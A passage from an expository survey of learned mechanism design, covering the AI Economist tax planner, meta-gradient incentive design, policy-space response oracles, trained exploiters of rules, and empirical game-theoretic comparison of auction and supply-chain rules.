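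| Equality × total income | 12% | 8.6% |

A first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a gain of 16% on the trade-off between equality and productivity. The Saez tax was a strong baseline. Calculating it requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and the usual regression gave 0.87. Zheng and colleagues instead tried a range of values and used the one that produced the highest welfare, about 3.

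The formula seems to have performed worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins made the most skilled builder buy less wood and stone. This reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who never earned enough to pay that rate.

### Agents that game the tax

The agents also learned to move income from one tax year to another, an exploit that nobody had programmed. With four agents, the learned schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and taxed the brackets from 160 to 510 lightly. A simplified version shows how agents can lower their tax by concentrating income in one year. Suppose the tax is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and zero on everything else. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 60 each time, or 120 in total. If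 it earns all 320 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it pays only 60.

Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where the rate rises with income. This schedule prevents the exploit by design, because agents can't lower their total tax by making their income uneven if rates never fall as income rises. The planner did not adopt rising rates. It lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still raised the most revenue overall and produced the highest welfare.

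So a planner trained in this way can find a good rule for agents that game it, and blocking every exploit isn't always the best policy. This doesn't show that the rule would work as well against other agents. The reported scores average the last 3,000 episodes of training, so they come from agents that had adapted alongside the planner. Those agents could move income between years but couldn't hide it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions. Repeated runs converged on similar schedules, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but they all used the same learning algorithm and the same list of actions.

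Later work has produced mixed results. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the core of the method from its published description and ran it on a smaller map, with tax years of 10 steps instead of 100. Even with the staged training, their planner never settled at a higher level of welfare than US federal tax rates achieved. They suspect that suddenly introducing taxes destabilised learning and that the schedule is hard to tune. This suggests that the original result depended on careful staging, though the study wasn't an exact replication.

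*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the planner and the workers with language models. It simulated up to 100 workers, with personas and incomes based on US census data. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93% above the level under US federal rates. A grid search starting from that schedule raised welfare 114% above the same baseline, so the planner had not found the best schedule for its simulated workers.

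*ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) generalises the two-layer design. Its outer layer can set taxes, fit a simulation to real data, or search for settings that calm a volatile market. The two layers take turns making gradient updates, each treating the other's current policy as fixed. In the toy audit, treating the agents' policy as fixed led the designer to abolish audits. It can work in ADAGE because the agents' policies take the outer layer's settings as an input, so a fixed policy can still react to a new setting. Evans and colleagues aim to approximate a Stackelberg equilibrium and do not address convergence guarantees. They compare their tax policy only with having no taxes, which is a much easier baseline to beat than the Saez formula.

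### Differentiating through a learning step

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, MetaGrad, doesn't need agents that have practised with many rules. It is an example of meta-gradient learning, in which one learner calculates how its choices affect another learner's updates. The agents play under the current incentives, and each makes one learning update. The updated agents then play again, and the designer uses this second round of play to adjust the incentives. If η stands for the incentives and θ′ for the agents' policies after the update, the designer follows

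dV/dη = (dθ′/dη) × (dV/dθ′) − (the marginal cost of the incentives).

This resembles the earlier use of the chain rule to differentiate through a best response, but here the designer differentiates through a single learning step instead. The designer needs access to the agents' parameters and gradients, or a model that imitates the agents.

A small game called Escape Room shows the benefit. In its five-agent version, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if two others lose 1 each by pulling a lever. The designer can pay an agent up to 2 for an action. The best plan is to pay two agents slightly more than 1 each to pull the lever, for a net total of about 26. MetaGrad found this plan. A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for its settings. A payment changes behaviour only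 after the agents have learned from it, so the reward in the same episode doesn't show whether the payment worked.

Looking one update ahead may still not be enough. In the toy audit, suppose q is 0.3, the agent works honestly half the time, and it learns by a standard policy gradient (with a logistic policy and a learning rate of 1). Raising q by 0.01 costs the designer 0.005 in audits. After one update, this increase has raised the probability of honest work by only about 0.0006, so a designer that looks one update ahead still cuts audits. The effect on honesty grows with each update, but it takes more than eight updates to outweigh the cost. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* that stopping after a few follower updates has worked well on many practical tasks but can't guarantee the best rule.

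MetaGrad beat both the rebuilt planner and the US federal rates in Gather-Trade-Build when all agents learned from scratch. However, one of its runs with pre-trained agents shows that results can mislead when agents have only partly adapted. Social welfare peaked at episode 1,300, when high taxes on skilled agents had made incomes almost equal but those agents had not yet cut back their work. They soon did, and productivity fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900. It recovered only after the designer changed the taxes.

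A designer who kept the highest-scoring version from that run would have chosen the taxes that led to the collapse, because those taxes were scored before the agents had adapted to them. Keeping the best version was valid in the auction experiments described earlier because the buyers' response was recomputed for each mechanism.

### Scoring during adaptation or after it

Meta-gradient designers try to influence how agents learn. A Stackelberg designer looks for a rule that still works once the agents have finished adapting, however long that takes. Neither aim is a mistake in itself, but they can favour different rules.

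In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) deliberately score a mechanism over the followers' whole learning period. In one of their games, four players with unequal budgets choose how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before the mechanism divides it among them. The learned mechanism produced higher welfare than standard ways of dividing the money, both with simulated players and in an experiment with 236 groups of people, although the experiment lost 39% of its responses to dropouts. Each group played a mechanism for only ten rounds, so the learning period was the entire game and it made sense to count it.

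The coordination experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, described earlier, shows why this choice can change the winner. The leader earns 2 if both sides choose option A and 1 if both choose B. The follower earns 2 if both choose B but only 0.001 if both choose A. The follower has ten games to learn before one final game. If only the final game counts, the leader should commit to A.

Now suppose all 11 games count. If the follower takes k games to start playing A, committing to A earns the leader 2(11 − k). Committing to B earns about 11, assuming the follower goes along with B at once, so A is better only if k is at most 5. If each mismatch also costs the leader 5, A earns 22 − 7k and is better only if the follower starts playing A after at most one mismatch. This fits the earlier results, in which most of the trained leaders settled for B when the learning games counted, and all of them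 did when mismatches also carried a penalty.

The conflict disappears if the rule lasts long enough. With a follower that needs five games to learn A, committing to A is better from the 36th game onwards, even with the penalty. For a rule that has to withstand exploiters, scoring after adaptation is usually the better choice, because an exploit keeps working for as long as the rule stays in force. Scoring during adaptation can reward a rule that merely takes a while to exploit, which helps only if the designer can replace the rule before the exploiters catch up.

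### Giving followers time to catch up

The simplest remedy is to update the designer more slowly. Karten and colleagues varied how many steps the planner gave workers to adapt before changing the taxes again. With 8 steps the planner reached 62.3% of the best achievable welfare, and with 128 steps it reached 90.0%. Doubling the interval to 256 steps brought no further gain, since workers had stopped adjusting after about 120. Runs with longer intervals were also longer overall, so the planner made a similar number of decisions with 8 steps (about 39) and with 128 (about 47). The improvement therefore seems to come from better-adapted workers and not from extra attempts by the planner.

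*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) gives conditions under which incentives and strategies converge when they change on different timescales. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that the designer and followers can update at the same time, one step each per round, and still reach the best rule if the followers take larger steps. The designer's early gradient estimates are biased, but the bias fades as the followers approach equilibrium. The main proof requires the game to have a unique equilibrium, which many games lack.

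Equal update budgets are meant to stop either side from gaining an advantage through extra training. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses them to train detectors of state-run propaganda accounts against simulated accounts that learn to evade detection. The paper describes each update as only a partial best response. Equal budgets don't show how a detector would do against an attacker with more time.

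Tian and Rizoiu also replay earlier opponents. With a fixed probability, the accounts face an old version of the detector, and the detector trains on behaviour from an earlier stage. Otherwise each side can overfit to its current opponent and forget how to deal with tactics that the opponent has dropped. In the three-cheat example, a designer blocking cheat B could remove the block on cheat A without lowering its score, because no current exploiter still uses A.

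Replay doesn't help with followers whose behaviour has become nearly fixed. In the audit example, if a policy-gradient agent that already works honestly 99% of the time is given a new incentive to cheat, its behaviour changes about 640 times less in one update than that of an agent that is honest half the time. If the designer weakens the audit for such an agent, the change will look harmless for a long time. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by rewarding agents for keeping some randomness in their behaviour. Balaguer and colleagues avoid it by drawing new participants for every designer update, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues by restarting seller learning for each rule, but both methods bring back the extra computation that simultaneous training was meant to avoid.

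A compromise that takes less compute is to search for a mechanism by training designer and agents simultaneously, freeze the result, and then train new attackers against it. Tian and Rizoiu trained new attackers for 100 rounds against each finished detector. Their best detector missed 18% to 23% of the newly trained accounts, compared with 15% of the adaptive accounts in their main evaluation.

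## How is a growing population of exploiters built?

Replaying earlier opponents, as Tian and Rizoiu do, stops a designer from forgetting old tactics, but it doesn't settle which opponents to replay or how often. In the double oracle method, a payoff table determines both. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the method in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), where a robot plans a route while an adversary places sensors. The full list of routes and sensor layouts is far too long to write out, so the method keeps a short list for each side and adds to it whenever that side finds a better reply to the other.

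Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to games where nobody can calculate the best reply and a learning algorithm has to find one. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Simulate every strategy in the population against every opposing one and record the average payoffs. This table is the empirical game.
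2. Solve the table. The result is a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of its strategies.
3. Train a new strategy for each player that earns as much as possible against the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new strategies to the population, fill in the missing entries and go back to step 2.

In a search for exploits, the strategies trained in step 3 are the exploiters, and the mixture determines how often a candidate faces each one.

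### When the loop may stop

Double oracle stops when neither new strategy gains more than a chosen tolerance ε over the current mixtures. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) explain in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* why it must eventually stop. The mixtures are an equilibrium of the table, so no strategy already in the table can gain anything. Any strategy that gains must therefore be new, and a finite game has only finitely many strategies. When the loop stops, no strategy in the whole game gains more than ε, so the mixtures are an ε-equilibrium.

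This guarantee holds only with a finite set of strategies, accurate payoffs, a mixture that is an equilibrium of the payoff table, and an exact best response. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds the table's equilibrium quickly, but an exact best response is hard to find. If a learning algorithm supplies the responses, the loop stops when the algorithm fails to find a gain, so the stopping rule checks measured regret, not true regret.

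### Rock, paper and a missing move

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the population starts with only rock.

| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Regret inside the table | Best response in the full game | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0 | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 0 | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | No move gains | 0 |

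In the second row, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so an agent limited to those two moves would always play paper. This strategy is stable and has zero regret inside the table, but scissors beats it every time. The agent is therefore exactly as exploitable as it was with only rock, even though the population has doubled. This does no harm if the oracle is exact, because the next round adds scissors. If the oracle can't find scissors, the search stops at the second row and produces an agent that always loses to scissors.

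A population's worst-case loss also depends on how its strategies are mixed. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds would limit the loss against any opponent to 1/3. But the equilibrium of the table never plays rock, because rock is only useful against scissors, which isn't in the table yet. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, measure a population by the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture of its strategies can achieve, which they call population exploitability. It is 1 for rock alone, 1/3 for rock and paper, and 0 for all three. The second round therefore improved the population, but the equilibrium didn't benefit because it left out rock.

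Other mixtures can stall the search. Suppose step 2 gives rock and paper equal weight. Paper then earns 0.5 on average and scissors earns 0, so the best response is paper, which the population already contains. The search reaches scissors only if it stores paper a second and third time, which gives paper more weight in the mixture.

### Why one best response at a time can be slow

Zhang and Sandholm construct a game in which double oracle converges slowly. Two players each name a number, and the higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. If the largest number in the opponent's mixture is 7, then 8 scores better than any higher number, because only 8 earns 2 points against 7. Each round therefore raises the largest number in the population by at most one.

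The players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, so a game with few states can contain a huge range of numbers, about a million with 20 digits. If both players start in the lower half, which happens a quarter of the time with random starts, double oracle needs more than half a million rounds, even though a population containing only the highest number would have been enough. A best response earns the most against the current opponents, but it can be a poor strategy to add to the population.

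Zhang and Sandholm prove a similar exponential bound for a general-sum game, where the players' gains and losses need not cancel out. This result assumes that the least helpful equilibrium is chosen whenever a table has several. They note that double oracle is usually fast in practice and often produces strong play after tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to list. The bounds rule out a general guarantee that double oracle is fast, but they are little help in predicting its speed on any particular auction or grader.

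Switching to a different mixture solver doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any solver that uses only the current table, there is a game with N strategies in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or needs at least N − 1 rounds. Strategies outside the table can't influence such a solver, so an adversary who knows how it works can design the rest of the game around it. For these same games, another solver reaches an equilibrium within S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies the equilibrium uses, but it needs payoffs from the full game, which a designer doesn't have.

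### Diversity and choosing what to add

An obvious remedy is a diversity objective, which rewards each new strategy both for earning a high payoff and for differing from those already in the population. In the stalled search above, paper's payoff was 0.5 higher than that of scissors, so a novelty bonus larger than 0.5 would have made the oracle choose scissors. But not every difference is useful. An exploiter of an automatic check could earn the bonus by formatting the same cheat in a new way.

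Global PSRO, which Zhang and colleagues propose, judges each candidate strategy by how it would change the population's exploitability. In each round, it first draws several mixtures of the existing strategies, most of them at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each response and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It also adds the strongest attack it found against the enlarged population. To save computation, a single neural network plays all the candidate responses, taking the mixture as an input.

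Their largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding card game. Every method had the same limit on simulated play, and play in the second phase counted towards it.

| Method | Population exploitability after 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| The same with a diversity objective | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
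| The same with a diversity objective | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL (one shared network), best version | 0.244 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

The diversity objective made early results worse with all four mixture solvers tested. By the end, it had improved results with three of them, and the small loss with the fourth, the equilibrium mixture, was within the variation between runs. This pattern would make sense if seeking novelty lowers payoff at first but the wider population raises it later. Adding a diversity objective to the first phase of Global PSRO helped clearly in one poker game and inconsistently elsewhere.

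In smaller games, Global PSRO lost most of its advantage when it chose among its candidates at random, so much of that advantage seems to come from the selection step. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, ordinary PSRO did slightly better than Global PSRO. The Goofspiel figures are averages of four runs. They were estimated using trained opponents because an exact calculation would have taken too much computation, so the true values could be higher.

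### Sharing experience between best responses

PSRO normally trains each player's response in its own set of simulated games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set of games played by the current mixtures and compute every player's response from it. With two players, this halves the number of training games.

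The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker, where ordinary play covers every situation. In Leduc poker, a larger game, it stalled at a much higher exploitability than ordinary PSRO. The recorded games contain only moves that the current mixtures play, so a response computed from them can't make good use of other moves. A designer who trains exploiters on logs of normal use would have the same problem, because the logs don't contain exploits that no user has tried.

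To fix this, the players deviate while the data are gathered. With probability δ, a player follows the response it is currently training instead of its mixture. At δ = 0.5, this method used half as many training games as ordinary PSRO and came close to its accuracy. Training the responses separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap. Deviating at random helped less, and beyond δ = 0.4 it was worse than not deviating.

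Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that in two-player zero-sum games the final mixtures are an equilibrium to within ε + 2Rδ, where R is the range of possible payoffs and ε is the error of each response. At δ = 0.5, the best-performing setting, the second term equals R. Regret can never exceed R, so the bound is trivial at that setting, and the support for it comes entirely from the experiments, which used three random seeds.

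### Oracles that write code

A language model can also supply the responses. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the rules of a game and the code of the current opponents, or a summary of it, and asks for a program that beats them. If the program loses, the model is given the score and revises the program. The resulting exploiters are readable, so a designer can learn what an exploit does before deciding how to respond to it. The model also starts with general knowledge of strategy that a reinforcement learner would have to discover by trial and error.

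The method was tested in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots from past programming competitions. Playing at random breaks even on average against any opponent, so to win, a player has to spot patterns in its opponent's moves without becoming predictable itself. After 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most balanced version won by 160 points on average and lost by 38 to its toughest opponent. PSRO with a standard reinforcement learner lost by 109 on average and by 423 at worst. When the language model received no information about its opponents, its programs won by 135 on average but lost by 614 at worst.

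Results also depend on which opponents the model is shown. They were generally better when it was always shown the top five strategies than when it was shown only those with significant weight in the current mixture. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest counter-strategy, so the model is shown a single opponent and writes a program that beats it but is brittle against the rest. In the second row of the rock-paper-scissors table, for example, all the weight is on paper, so a model shown only paper could write a program that loses to rock.

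In repeated Leduc poker, the strongest version used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs by having a language model modify them. Its worst result was a loss of 4.4 over 100 hands, against an opponent playing a nearly optimal strategy. The reinforcement learner's worst loss was 58.4. The weaker the code-writing oracle, the more it lost. These losses were to a fixed set of opponents, so an attacker trained specifically against the finished programs might do considerably better.

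In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes policies for solving mazes or driving a car, and it also writes their opponents, which are environments where those policies fail. The payoff table records how often each policy succeeds in each environment, and the mixture of policies maximises the lowest success rate across the environments.

As the environments got harder, the newest policy got worse at some of the earlier ones, while the mixture kept its performance. In a driving test on a town that the search hadn't used, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the newest policy 62%, and an equal-weight mixture of all the policies 13%. Most of the benefit here therefore came from weighting the policies well, and keeping old ones was not enough by itself. On the mazes held back for testing, which were easier, the newest policy did as well as the mixture. These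 figures come from two runs, each of which produced its own environments.

COvolve's zero-sum payoff rewards the environment writer most when every policy fails, so an impossible maze would get a perfect score. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this with handwritten functions that keep the environments solvable.

### What changes when the trained object is a rule

Designers of auctions or graders usually want honest participants to do well, so their games are general-sum. In the toy example from the first section, an honest agent earns 0.6 and its work is worth 1 to the designer. Suppose a saboteur's submissions reduce the designer's payoff by 5 and earn the saboteur nothing. A zero-sum search would rank the saboteur as the worst exploiter, even though any self-interested agent would rather work honestly. The saboteur belongs in the population if malicious agents are a real concern. Otherwise,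 it uses up training that should go towards the three cheats, which agents have a reason to use.

A general-sum table is also harder to solve because it can have several equilibria, some better for the designer than others, and no efficient general method is known for finding even one. Zhang and colleagues leave general-sum games to future work because population exploitability is much harder to compute in them.

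PSRO's guarantee applies to a mixture of rules, but a designer normally has to commit to one rule and announce it. Suppose one rule blocks cheat A and another blocks cheat B, leaving cheat C aside. If the designer picks between them by coin toss after the agent has chosen its behaviour, A earns 0.4 on average and B earns 0.3. Honest work earns 0.6, so according to the table this mixture deters both cheats. But if the agent sees the rule first, it uses whichever cheat is still open and earns 0.8 or 0.9. A mixture of rules protects the designer only while agents can't tell which rule applies. The random audit worked for the same reason, because an agent couldn't tell whether its work would be checked.

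Finally, each change of rule alters the payoffs of existing exploiters, whereas a new strategy in poker adds a row to the payoff table and leaves the old entries correct. Blocking cheat A, for example, lowers its payoff from 0.9 to −0.1, so the designer has to rerun every stored exploiter under the new rule. If agents also affect one another, each rule needs its own table. Twenty exploiters form 210 pairs, including each one paired with a copy of itself, so ten candidate rules need 2,100 entries. Comparing many mechanisms therefore requires its own estimation methods.

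Rerunning old exploiters shows only whether the old exploits still work, so the designer also has to train new ones against each new rule.

### A worked case with six rounds of exploiters

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this procedure to a learned update rule called DUOS. After each match, a neural network uses what the agent experienced to change the agent's strategy. The rule doesn't set anyone's payoffs, so it isn't a mechanism in the full sense, and the game stays the same throughout. But the rule is fixed before the exploiters respond to it, so the problem has the same leader-follower structure.

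The researchers first trained the rule for 800 steps against copies of itself, simple learners and two fixed strategies. Six rounds followed, each with four parts:

1. They froze the rule and trained a new exploiter to earn as much as possible over a series of 100 matches. Before each match, the exploiter saw the agent's current strategy, which a real opponent would not.
2. They simulated every earlier version of the rule against every exploiter so far and put the rule's payoffs in a table.
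3. Linear programming then found the mixture of exploiters that kept the best of the earlier versions to the lowest score.
4. They trained the rule for another 200 steps. Exploiters drawn from this mixture made up 30% of its opponents. The rest were copies of itself, simple learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

To test the result, they trained a fresh exploiter for twice as long as those in the population. The main zero-sum test was repeated matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The exploiter's gain per round of the game fell from 0.376 before the six rounds of training to 0.144 after them, and it fell in all 10 runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is general-sum, the gain fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a change well within the noise, and it rose in two of the five runs.

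In matching pennies, the rule also improved against opponents from outside the population. It beat three of the six other methods in a tournament before the exploiter rounds, and all six afterwards. This is good evidence that the later training helped, but it doesn't show how much the exploiters contributed, because the earlier version had 800 training steps and the final one had 2,000, against more varied opponents. A fair comparison would give the earlier version the same extra training without exploiters.

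The weaker result in the prisoner's dilemma could be due to how the table scores exploiters. Each exploiter learned to maximise its own payoff, but the mixture weights exploiters by how low they keep the rule's score. Lee and colleagues point out that these two goals are equivalent in matching pennies but not in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, an opponent that always defects keeps the rule's score low, but if the rule defects in return, the opponent earns much less than the 3 points per round it would get from mutual cooperation. The mixture can therefore favour damaging opponents over profitable ones, as in the saboteur example. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the weaker result could also be due to chance, since there were only five runs and little exploitability to remove.

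A result from the game of Chicken is more worrying for designers, because the rule that scored higher in a tournament was also easier to exploit. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if neither does, both get 0. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Lee and colleagues compared a rule trained on Chicken with one trained on the prisoner's dilemma and moved to Chicken unchanged. The Chicken-trained rule scored 2.11 in the tournament and the other scored 1.81, but a fresh exploiter gained 0.885 per round from the Chicken-trained rule, compared with 0.020 from the other.

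The Chicken-trained rule had learned to swerve when its opponent wouldn't. Swerving gave it a payoff of 1 instead of 0, but also made refusing to swerve profitable for the opponent. In a zero-sum game, scoring better against exploiters is the same as being harder to exploit, but in a general-sum game, training against exploiters can teach a rule to yield to them. Similarly, the AI Economist's tax planner kept a schedule that its agents gamed, because that schedule still produced the highest welfare. A designer who wants exploitation to be unprofitable has to make that part of the training objective.

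## How are whole mechanisms compared when each one creates a different game?

Empirical mechanism design uses simulations to compare rules by how agents would settle down under each of them. It builds on a method that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, in which analysts estimate a game's payoffs from simulated play instead of deriving them from a formula. The designer repeats six steps:

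1. Choose some settings for the rule, such as a few minimum prices for an auction.
2. Choose a list of strategies and simulate combinations of them many times under each setting.
3. Average the payoffs, which gives a separate empirical game for each setting.
4. Find an ε-equilibrium of each game, checking only for gains from switching to another strategy on the list.
5. Score each setting by what the designer gets at that equilibrium, for example the auction's revenue.
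6. Use the scores to choose the next settings.

PSRO can supply the strategies in step 2, but many studies use handwritten ones. Solving for an equilibrium matters because an exploit may benefit an agent only until everyone uses it, or only once everyone does.

### Storage costs in a trading competition

*Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) was the first study to describe itself in these terms. It studied a competition between trading programs, which Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman analyse in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*. Six programs play computer manufacturers that buy components, assemble PCs and sell them over 220 simulated days. In the first tournament, the programs bought far too many components at the start. Early orders were cheap because suppliers charged more as their capacity filled, and a large early order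 also left less for rivals.

The organisers changed several rules to discourage strategic early buying, but Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that it remained important the following year. They also describe a new strategy in the finals that aimed to block other agents' access to supplies.

Vorobeychik and colleagues then asked whether a different storage cost, the charge for keeping components in stock, would have solved the problem. They built an empirical game for each of five storage costs and estimated how much the programs would buy early in equilibrium. Higher storage costs reduced early buying, but they concluded that probably no cost in the range they considered reasonable would have reduced it enough. Gatchel and Wellman (2026) report in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to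 Mechanism Design* that none of the five settings deterred the early buying without sacrificing profitability.

A designer can learn more from an estimate of how agents respond across the whole range of storage costs than from one cost that fails. The estimate can show that the organisers need to change something else, such as the prices that make early orders attractive, whereas the obvious response to a single failure is to try a higher storage cost.

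The finding still depends on which strategies the tables include. It would hold if they left out a better way of buying early, because the true problem would then be even worse. But if they left out a profitable way of buying late, a moderate storage cost might have been enough. The model's predictions matched what happened in the real tournament, which is some evidence that its strategies were realistic.

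Vorobeychik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated best setting is consistent, meaning it converges to the true best setting as the amount of data grows. Because this result concerns unlimited data, a designer can't use it to work out how far off an estimate from a particular number of simulations might be.

### Searching a continuous range of rules

Five storage costs can be tested one by one, but a rule with several adjustable numbers has too many combinations for that. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman, 2012) automates the choice of settings with simulated annealing, which tries changes to the current settings and sometimes accepts a worse result, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

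Their games have two players, whose private values and possible bids can be any number in a range, so no payoff table can list all the strategies. Instead, a solver calculates each player's exact best response to the other's strategy and repeats this until the strategies stop changing. The search rejects a rule if they don't stop changing.

The search also requires that players do at least as well by joining as by staying out. It can't check this for every possible private value, so it checks a random sample. If it finds no violations in 50 sampled values, the designer can be 95% confident that the condition holds for at least 94% of possible values. That seems adequate for an auction, where a violation means a few bidders stay away, but it would be much less reassuring for a rare exploit that one agent could use repeatedly.

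Vorobeychik and colleagues tested the search on problems where they could work out the best rule by hand. In one of these, two people want different things and each submits a bid. The higher bidder gets its way and compensates the other by paying h times its own bid plus k times the losing bid. The designer wants the winner and the loser to gain similar amounts on average. When private values are uniform between 0 and 1, the gap between their expected gains is

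(2h + k) / (9(h + k)).

The smallest possible gap, 1/9, occurs when h = 0, so that the payment depends only on the losing bid. Without using this formula, the search started from h = 0.5 and k = 0, where the gap is 2/9, and found h = 0 and k = 1. It also reached the optimum from every random starting point.

People don't bid truthfully under the rule it found. Someone with value t bids t/3 + 1/6, so a person with a value of 0.1 bids 0.2 and someone with 0.9 bids about 0.47. The person with the higher value still wins. The only truthful rule of this form has a gap of 2/9, so insisting on truthful bidding would have doubled the inequality. By a theorem called the revelation principle, a truthful rule can match the outcome of any other rule, but that truthful rule may fall outside the family the designer is searching.

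Results on harder problems were more mixed. Among auctions with seven adjustable numbers, the search for maximum social welfare found an optimal rule, but the search for maximum revenue reached about 0.3, compared with 1/3 for the best truthful auction in the same family.

Nobody knew the best rule for a version with spiteful bidders, who lose out when their rival gains. A search for revenue alone reached 0.44. A search for revenue and welfare combined found a rule with a revenue of 0.52, so the first search had missed a rule that raised at least 18% more revenue. Success on problems with known answers is therefore good evidence that the software works, but weaker evidence that it will find the best rule for other problems.

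### What a sampling guarantee covers

Simulated payoffs are averages of noisy results, so one rule can look better than another by luck. In another paper called *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020) control this error with the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework. A PAC guarantee for a simulated game means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated payoff is within ε of its true average.

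The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray. If payoffs span a range of width c and the tables contain N entries in total, the number of simulations needed for each entry is

m = c² × ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

Halving the error takes four times as many simulations. Adding entries is cheap by comparison, because N appears inside a logarithm.

An error of ε in the payoff estimates can produce an error of 2ε in regret, because regret is the difference between two payoffs, and one estimate may be too high while the other is too low. As Wellman and colleagues note, a designer who wants to estimate regret to within ε therefore needs to estimate payoffs to within ε/2.

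Suppose the designer estimates payoffs for the toy rule that blocks cheats A and B, using simulations whose results span a range of width 1. The table lists honest work, A and B. About 24,000 simulations per entry are enough to put all three payoffs within 0.01 of their true averages with 95% confidence. To cover ten such rules at once, the designer needs about 35,000 per entry. The regret of honest work is then 0, give or take 0.02.

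But cheat C still earns 0.1 more than honest work. The guarantee is correct because it covers only sampling error for the strategies in the table, and C isn't in the table. Running another million simulations would narrow the margin of error around 0 without bringing the estimate closer to 0.1.

Viqueira and colleagues assume that agents play an approximate equilibrium and show how to learn approximately optimal mechanism settings when the designer has a finite number to choose from. For larger design spaces they use Bayesian optimisation as a heuristic. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries settings that look promising or whose scores are uncertain. This beat standard baselines in a simplified model of an advertising exchange, where the designer set a minimum price for each auction. The bidders there followed plausible rules of thumb, so neither the theory nor the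 experiment covers a bidder who invents a new strategy.

PAC bounds can also be very loose. In an auction example from Wellman and colleagues, with two strategies and 20 simulations per payoff, the bound guarantees payoffs only to within 5.63, which is far too wide to be useful in that game. The equilibrium they calculated had a regret of just 0.01.

Bootstrapping gave a more useful estimate. It builds new tables by redrawing at random from the existing simulation results, and recalculates regret in each one. Across 50 tables, regret averaged 0.24 and was below 0.72 in 95% of them. This estimate is not a guarantee, and it has the same limitation as the PAC bound, because redrawing old results can't produce a new strategy.

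### Predicting payoffs across rules

Building a separate table for each mechanism quickly takes too much computation. Gatchel and Wellman study a search engine that auctions four advertising slots to five bidders, who choose among ten strategies. Only the number of bidders using each strategy matters, but that still leaves 2,002 combinations. Tables for all 300 settings of the auction rule would need about 600,000 entries, each averaged over many simulated auctions.

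They instead train one neural network on simulations from many settings. The network takes the rule's setting and the other bidders' mix of strategies, and predicts what a bidder would earn from each of the ten strategies. They call the resulting games a game family. Simulations at one setting help the network predict payoffs at nearby settings, so the designer can examine rules that nobody has simulated.

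The rule in question is the reserve, the lowest quality-adjusted bid that can win a slot. Bidders bid once, see the provisional result and try to revise their bids, but a revision arrives in time only with some probability. Gatchel and Wellman compared two kinds of network. The *ex ante* network predicts a bidder's average payoff. The *interim* network also takes the bidder's own quality score and value per click as inputs, and the researchers average its predictions afterwards.

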